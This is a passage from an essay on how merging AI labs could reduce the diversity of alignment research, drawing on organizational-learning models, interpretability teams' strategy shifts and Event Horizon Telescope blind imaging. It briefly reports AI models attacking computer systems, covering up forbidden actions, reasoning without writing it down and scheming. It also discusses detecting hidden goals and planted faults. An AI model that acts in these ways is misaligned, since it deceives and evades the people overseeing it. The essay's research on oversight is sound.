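An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of wrongly dropping a good alignment approach. If four groups judge it independently, the chance that all of them drop it is:

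0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

That is about one time in 625. Now suppose that half the time the groups effectively share one judgement, perhaps because they have all read the same discouraging paper. The chance that all four drop the approach becomes:

(0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.0016) ≈ 0.10

| How often the four groups share one judgement | Chance that all four drop the good approach |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.16% |
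| 10% of the time | 2.1% |
| 50% of the time | 10.1% |
| 90% of the time | 18.0% |
| Always, as in a merged lab with one decision | 20% |

Even a little shared judgement removes much of the protection that independent groups provide. At 10% shared judgement, the approach disappears about 13 times as often as it would with full independence. Adding groups barely helps once shared judgement is common. Having ten groups instead of four lowers the chance of losing the approach in the middle row only from 10.08% to 10.00%.

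The last row assumes that a merged lab is no more reliable than one of the original groups, which understates its reliability if the errors come from chance. In the pooled-trials example, merging cut the risk of a misleading result from 25% to 10%. Four separate labs that are each misled 25% of the time, and share a judgement half the time, would all be misled about 12.7% of the time, so the merged lab would do slightly better.

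Pooling gives no such advantage if the mistake comes from a flawed test or a director's prejudice. A merger therefore looks reasonable for questions where noisy data is the main difficulty, but much riskier for questions where researchers could all misread the data in the same way. The most important alignment questions seem to be of the second kind.

The illustration may also overstate the advantage of independent groups. If three groups drop an approach and the fourth continues, the fourth has only part of the field's staff and may not finish in time. Even if it does, the others have to be willing to believe its results.

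### What a single lab could do better

So far the question has been whether everyone might drop a good approach, and for that one group that continues can be enough. A different calculation applies if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe. Suppose four developers each have an independent 20% chance of relying on a flawed approach to align a dangerously powerful AI. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

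1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.59

A single developer with the same failure rate would do it 20% of the time. Keeping developers independent preserves good ideas but also gives bad ones more chances to do harm. Zollman's models leave out this risk, because a community that picks the worse arm only gets a few more failures.

This is a serious argument for putting the decision to build or release a dangerous system under one authority, but not for making everyone follow the same research plan. Hadshar and Davidson mention an arrangement that would separate the two, in which several projects continue but need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable AI.

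They also suggest a central project that does only the initial training and safety testing, while private companies adapt and sell the models. That would limit the project's power, but training and testing are the wrong things to centralize if the aim is to avoid shared errors. If the project's tests missed a fault, every company would start from the same faulty model.

A merger could also give researchers more time. Waiting is risky for a careful lab in a close race, but merging with its nearest rivals would remove that risk while everyone outside the merger was well behind. The main uncertainty is whether China would be that far behind. Hadshar and Davidson guess that a single Western project would intensify the race with China, which might build faster, try harder to steal the models, or even blockade Taiwan to slow the project. But they acknowledge China might lack the computing power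 to keep up, in which case the merged project's lead would grow.

The other advantage of a merger is that it could increase funding for unpopular research. Separate labs are tempted to free ride, each waiting for another to pay for experiments on a neglected approach. A merged lab would get the whole benefit of such experiments, so it would have more reason to pay for them, though its managers might still decide not to. A lab with 3,000 staff could keep several unpopular approaches going, since a team of thirty would be only 1% of its staff.

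### Anthropic's interpretability team changes direction

A recent decision by Anthropic's interpretability team shows what other groups can add. For years, the team mainly tried to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how those components produce a model's behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

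Lindsey gives good reasons. Models have recently attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to monitor their internal activity directly.

The team still does basic science, and nothing suggests that a run of bad luck misled it. The decision resembles the commercial ones in the previous section, where a developer chooses what is useful now over something that might be better later. It could be right for Anthropic and still leave the field worse off if everyone else did the same.

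Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change. In its post, the team says it was disappointed by the progress of the older programme, including its own work, and recommends that more researchers judge their methods by their performance on concrete tasks. It describes full reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" and says it might still succeed with more time and investment.

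This advice about what the next researcher should work on was probably sensible when many people were pursuing the older aim, but it gets worse as more people follow it. Separate labs can each decide that the older aim already has enough people, and all leave at once. A unified lab could avoid this because it would know how many were left. But it could also judge every project by the same short-term results. A critical reply to Google DeepMind's post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that this standard favors work that beats simple alternatives on a task, whether or not it produces any understanding.

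The two teams' decisions also look less independent than one would expect from separate companies. The main example in Google DeepMind's post comes from Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which corrected Sonnet 4.5's test results. Both teams may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had never read each other's work.

### What the other groups might find

Some people kept working on the older aim of full understanding. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, argues that full understanding would help most where a model's behaviour can't show what is going on, for example if the model is scheming. Gao also argues that knowledge of why a method works is more likely to carry over to future models. Gao thanks Lindsey and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for comments, so even this disagreement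 took place within a closely connected group.

Apparent progress on the older aim depends heavily on how one measures it. Gao reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures available. A manager who used only those measures would close the programme. But in 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour in a small model. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't exact, because the team trains new models to be easier to interpret.

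A more surprising challenge came from Goodfire, an interpretability company. For years, much of the field believed in *superposition*, the theory that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. One famous piece of evidence was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If the theory was right, researchers had to separate the concepts in a network before they could study it, which was one reason they built sparse autoencoders.

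*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers misread this evidence. In 2019, Cammarata helped discover the best-known example of superposition, an image model that seemed to store information about cars in neurons for dogs. He now thinks the network never used the supposedly hidden information, and says that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second example of the right kind. In a preliminary audit of a modern language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely.

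Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends on what counts as a single job. Knowing what each neuron does would still not explain how billions of them produce a plan or a lie. Google DeepMind had other reasons to change direction, including the difficulty of interpreting models that reason at length and use tools.

But if Cammarata is even partly right, the field shared an error that more communication was unlikely to fix, because everyone relied on the same few examples. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and cut back after disappointing results. Those results might be stronger evidence against one method than against the older aim it was meant to serve. A lab that had left the subject entirely would have had difficulty finding this out.

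Suppose, again with invented numbers, that abandoning the older aim has a 20% chance of being a mistake, and that a small group that keeps pursuing it has a 25% chance of discovering the mistake in time. The group then gives the field a 5% chance of recovering an approach it would otherwise lose. That could easily be worth the salaries of thirty people. A second group would add less, especially if it used the same methods as the first.

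Companies like Goodfire could survive a merger of the frontier labs, but the merger could limit which models they can study. Cammarata's audit used a language model whose weights anyone can download. Under the draft treaty in Forethought's newsletter version, member countries could train models above a certain size only with the project's permission, and releasing the weights of the project's own models would need a two-thirds vote. Outside researchers could still study older and smaller models, but they would need the project's permission to check their conclusions on the most capable ones.

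## Arranging the flow of information inside one organization

Competing companies give a field some variety without planning to, but a merged lab would have to create it deliberately. Its managers could at least decide who works on what and when one team sees another's results. This may be necessary because, in an early model of learning inside organizations, an organization that teaches its members well can eliminate the disagreement it learns from.

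### Teaching people too quickly

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, modelled an organization as a group of people and a *code*, meaning the procedures and accepted beliefs that members learn. There are 30 yes-or-no facts about the world. Each of 50 people starts with a random belief about each fact, which may be right, wrong or neutral, and the code starts out neutral on everything. Two things then happen in every period:

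1. Wherever a member disagrees with the code, she adopts its belief with a fixed probability, the socialization rate. She ignores the code where it is neutral.
2. The organization finds the members who are right about more facts than the code is. On each fact, it may change the code to match the majority view among them, and a larger majority makes the change more likely.

Members never observe the facts directly and learn only from the code. The code improves only when some members know more than it contains. Learning stops once every member agrees with the code on everything, even where the code is wrong.

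March ran 80 simulations for each setting. Organizations ended up knowing more when their members learned slowly from the code, and they did best by far when the code also changed quickly. Suppose the code contains a false belief, and about 17 of the 50 members start out with the correct one. With a socialization rate of 90%, there is less than a 2% chance that any of the 17 still holds the correct belief after three periods. At 10%, about 12 still do, so the organization has time to learn from them.

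The organization gets stuck because the true belief has died out among its members. Some later work describes the model as an NK landscape, but it has no local peaks because each fact counts separately.

A mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a group whose members all learned at the mixture's average rate. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners knew more until everyone agreed. March points out that individuals therefore have no obvious reason to learn slowly, a problem much like free-riding on others' exploration.

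New recruits also helped if members learned quickly. They knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some were right where the code was wrong. Recruits mattered even more when the facts changed. When each fact had a 2% chance of reversing each period, an organization with fixed membership eventually did no better than chance, while one that replaced about 10% of its members each period stayed moderately accurate. A lab whose methods may stop working on the next AI model is in a similar position, and would lose much of this benefit by hiring only people who already share its views.

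It is generous to assume, as the model does, that an organization can tell which members know more than the code. A lab that used a flawed test to identify its best researchers would learn from the wrong people, even if it trained its recruits slowly.

### Teams with a few links between them

Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, removed the code and let people learn directly from each other. Each person had 100 beliefs in blocks of five, and a block earned five points only if all five beliefs were right. People belonged to groups of seven. In each period, a person had a 30% chance, on each belief, of adopting the majority view among the higher-scoring colleagues they were linked to. Fang and colleagues then replaced some links within groups with random links between groups, keeping the total number of links the same.

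Organizations scored highest when about 10% of the links ran between groups. For 280 people with six links each, that is 84 of the 840 links. With more links between groups, people learned faster but scored lower in the end, because their beliefs became alike too soon. When everyone was linked to everyone else, the average score was about 36.7 out of 100.

Completely isolated groups scored close to zero because most of what each group needed to know was in other groups. The chance that a person starts with all five beliefs in a block right is (1/3)⁵, or one in 243, so a group of seven starts with fewer than one correct block out of 20 on average.

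The published version, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010), reports that moderate linking also worked best when the researchers varied the problem's complexity, the rate of change and staff turnover. The 10% figure is less useful than the general idea, because it comes from small groups whose members can see who is doing better. A lab could apply the idea by giving each team its own meetings and having one or two members also attend another team's. It could also limit contact between teams to certain times, as in the experiments with intermittent contact.

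### Working blind and then comparing

The Event Horizon Telescope links radio telescopes around the world so that they work like a single telescope nearly as large as the Earth. In 2017, astronomers used it to observe the black hole in the galaxy M87. With so few telescopes, the data fitted a vast number of images, and the astronomers had to make many choices to produce one. They expected a ring, so they risked making choices that produced a ring.

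To reduce this risk, the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration divided its imaging work among four teams, as described in *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019). For seven weeks, members could not discuss their images with other teams, or even mention which data looked unreliable. Two teams used mainly the standard imaging method and two used a newer one. The teams submitted their images to a website. According to Physics Today's *What it took to capture a black hole*, everyone saw all four on 25 June 2018.

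Every image showed a ring about 40 microarcseconds across that was brighter in the south. The ring's thickness and overall brightness differed considerably between teams, so the astronomers had less reason to trust those details. The comparison took 28 team-weeks, whereas one team could have produced an image in seven weeks.

The astronomers then stopped working blind and tested three imaging programs on artificial data. Some of the data simulated a disk or a pair of bright spots, so a program that always produced a ring would have failed.

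*Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024) discusses the limits of this method. People with similar training may make similar choices even without talking to each other. All the teams used data from the same telescope array, because no other could have made the observation. The three programs also shared an assumption about the brightness of the central region.

Comparing methods can also reveal how uncertain an answer is. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way is harder to image because its appearance changes during an observation. *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023) reports three kinds of ring image and a few images with no ring. The astronomers still concluded there was a ring, but they could not say where it was brightest.

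An alignment lab could use blind teams to judge whether an AI model has a hidden goal. Each team would study the same records for a month without contact with the others and then submit its conclusion. This would give the lab independent checks on the same question. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, distinguish this benefit from the one in Zollman's models, which is that some scientists keep working on an unpopular theory. Using blind teams doesn't ensure that anyone will do so.

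### Paying for work that looks unpromising

Wu and O'Connor prefer to keep unpopular theories alive by coordinating research through funding rather than by limiting communication. Communication is hard to limit because scientists want to discuss their work and have many ways to do so. Limiting it also risks delay and lasting division, often for little benefit. Funding can keep people testing a theory while everyone still sees the results.

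They also describe several obstacles. Scientists usually choose their own topics, and their money comes from many sources. In the United States, businesses fund 72% of research and development and may not share the aims of public agencies. Specialized equipment and training make it expensive to change subjects, and people who work on unpromising theories are less likely to get credit for a discovery. Experts also disagree about which theories are promising.

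A unified lab could overcome most of these obstacles, because it would control the budget and could reward people for careful work on approaches that failed. But its managers would still have to decide which approaches were promising.

The lab could set aside a fixed share of its staff and computing power for approaches that look worse. Suppose it gives 5% of its resources to one such approach for two years. If the work is useless, the lab loses 10% of a year's output. If the approach turns out to be better, adopting it would raise output by 50% for five years, a gain of two and a half years' output. The effort breaks even if it has a 4% chance of leading to that discovery. A few people working full-time would probably achieve more than the whole staff working on it one day in twenty, because they would have time to learn the methods.

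March's work suggests another benefit of separate projects. They may do worse on average than one coordinated project, but their results vary more, so one of them may be exceptionally good. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best of four independent projects will typically be about one standard deviation above the average. The lab benefits only if it can recognize the best one. Variation is harmful when the aim is to avoid the worst outcome, such as the release of a dangerous system.

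There is also a case for keeping the reserved share small. *Cautious Exploitation*, a study of how organizations search for better options, finds that deliberate exploration works as expected when people can recognize a good option as soon as they find it. When people can judge an option only by using it, organizations do best if they mostly use the option they favour but change their beliefs slowly. Alignment often looks like the second case, so changing beliefs slowly may matter more than reserving a large share for exploration.

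Managers might spend even the reserved share on ideas close to their own. Under a **weighted lottery**, reviewers reject clearly weak proposals, perhaps accept a few outstanding ones, and choose among the rest at random, with better odds for those they prefer. A proposal with a 10% chance in each annual draw has a 41% chance of winning at least once in five years, whereas a committee that always ranked it last would never fund it. Wu and O'Connor recommend lotteries when experts disagree and an accurate answer is worth some delay. The drawback is that better proposals will sometimes lose.

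A team with an unpopular approach also needs long grants, to protect it from frequent reviews. In the earlier example of an approach that improves with practice, it took 21 projects to catch up with its rival's total successes. If managers reviewed the approach after each project, with a 10% chance of cancelling it each time, it would have only a 12% chance of reaching the twenty-first. Reviewing it after every seventh project, with the same chance of cancelling it, would raise that to 81%. But the lab would then take longer to stop work that was really failing.

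### Sharing data at once and verdicts later

Simulations and the clue-finding experiment suggest that people should share data freely but be more careful about sharing opinions. A lab could require teams to add all their results, including failures, to a common archive immediately. Each team would also write its own assessment of the rival approaches but keep it private until a fixed date, perhaps the end of each quarter.

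Teams would spend more time interpreting each other's data and might sometimes misread it. They would also go a few months without useful judgements. In Hallgren and colleagues' simulations, lacking such judgements slowed the poorly informed agents. Warnings about immediate danger would need an exception.

Delaying verdicts would make it harder for one prominent researcher to sway everyone else. It would not prevent the kind of lock-in that Zollman modelled, so the lab would still have to pay someone to keep testing the unpopular approach.

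### Separate tests for separate teams

If every team can see every test, they may all adjust their methods to pass the same ones. A lab could instead have each team write its own tests and hide them from the people developing the methods. The tests would have to stay hidden for as long as the lab used them, because a test is no longer an independent check once a developer has trained a model to pass it.

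In another example from astronomy, researchers on the BICEP2 experiment announced in 2014 that they had found evidence of gravitational waves from the early universe. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* explains that they had underestimated the effect of dust, which could account for the whole signal. Data from another instrument, Planck, revealed the mistake the same year.

The teams should also use different kinds of test, since tests of the same kind can share a weakness. Using different tests takes more work and makes results harder to compare, so the lab would also need some common tests.

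### Deciding in advance when to stop

A lab that protects unpopular approaches also needs a way to end them. It should set the criteria for stopping before the work begins, because supporters may later find reasons to continue, and opponents reasons to stop, whatever the results are.

The bandit model shows how much a patient rule can help. Suppose a new approach succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, and the established one succeeds 50%. The lab closes the new approach once failures outnumber successes by a chosen margin.

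| Margin | Chance of closing the approach if it is better | Average trials before closing it if it is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 5 |
| 4 | 20% | 20 |
| 8 | 4% | 40 |
| 12 | 0.8% | 60 |

The chance of wrongly rejecting a better approach is (0.4/0.6) raised to the power of the margin, so raising the margin from 1 to 12 cuts it from 67% to 0.8%. If the approach is worse, the larger margin takes 55 more trials on average, each losing a tenth of a success, so the lab gives up 5.5 successes. The lab would need a similar rule for deciding when the new approach has proved better.

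These figures assume that the test is reliable. When researchers can't count successes, the lab could use a concrete task as the test. For example, it might close an interpretability project if, after two years, its tools could not find a fault that another team had deliberately put into a model. The tools should also find no fault in a model without one, much as the imaging programs had to avoid producing a ring from a disk.

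The rule should assign the decision to someone outside both the team and its main rivals. It should also specify what would justify reopening the work, such as a new generation of AI models. If the lab keeps the code, data and records of failed attempts, a later team won't have to start again.

### When the researchers are AI agents

A lab can control AI agents much more precisely than it can control people. It can set March's socialization rate directly, for example by choosing how many of the lab's current conclusions each agent receives. It can make some agents slow learners without finding volunteers. It can also tell agents to copy a randomly chosen better method instead of the best one, a rule that worked well in Wu's simulations.

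Blind work is easier to enforce because a lab can give teams separate workspaces and check the logs for contact between them. Duplicating work may also cost less, since four runs of Anthropic's April experiment would cost about $72,000. A lab could also test several ways of organizing agents on problems with known answers before choosing one for harder problems.

But replacing an agent with a fresh copy of the same model doesn't add varied beliefs the way hiring March's recruits did. For the same reason, blind teams of agents should use different models, tools or data.

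Different starting directions may not be enough either, since the extra variety soon disappeared in Anthropic's later experiment. A lab could let agents read everyone's results but require them to spend their computing budget only on their assigned approach until that approach met the closing rule. Agents would be unable to leave a bad approach early, so the lab would have to choose the rule carefully.

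### The designs compared

The funding designs and closing rules don't restrict communication, so a lab could combine them with any of the others.

| Design | What the lab withholds, from whom and for how long | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow socialization | The lab's accepted views, from recruits, for their first months | Recruits repeat known mistakes | March's simulations |
| Semi-isolated teams | Most contact with other teams, while the work continues | Good ideas spread more slowly | Simulations by Fang and colleagues, and some experiments with people |
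| Blind teams | Other teams' analyses, from every team, for weeks | Duplicated work | The M87 images, a single case with no comparison group |
| Reserved share | Nothing | Some work leads nowhere | Bandit models and Wu and O’Connor's argument |
| Weighted lottery | Nothing | Some better proposals lose | Argument only |
| Long grants | Nothing | Failing work lasts longer | Argument, and models in which patience helps |
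| Data at once, verdicts later | Opinions, from other teams, until a fixed date | More work to interpret results, and delayed advice | Simulations, and indirect support from one experiment |
| Separate tests | Test details, from developers, while the tests are in use | Extra work and harder comparisons | Individual cases such as BICEP2 |
| Closing rules set in advance | Nothing | A bad rule can end good work or prolong bad work | Calculations from the bandit model |
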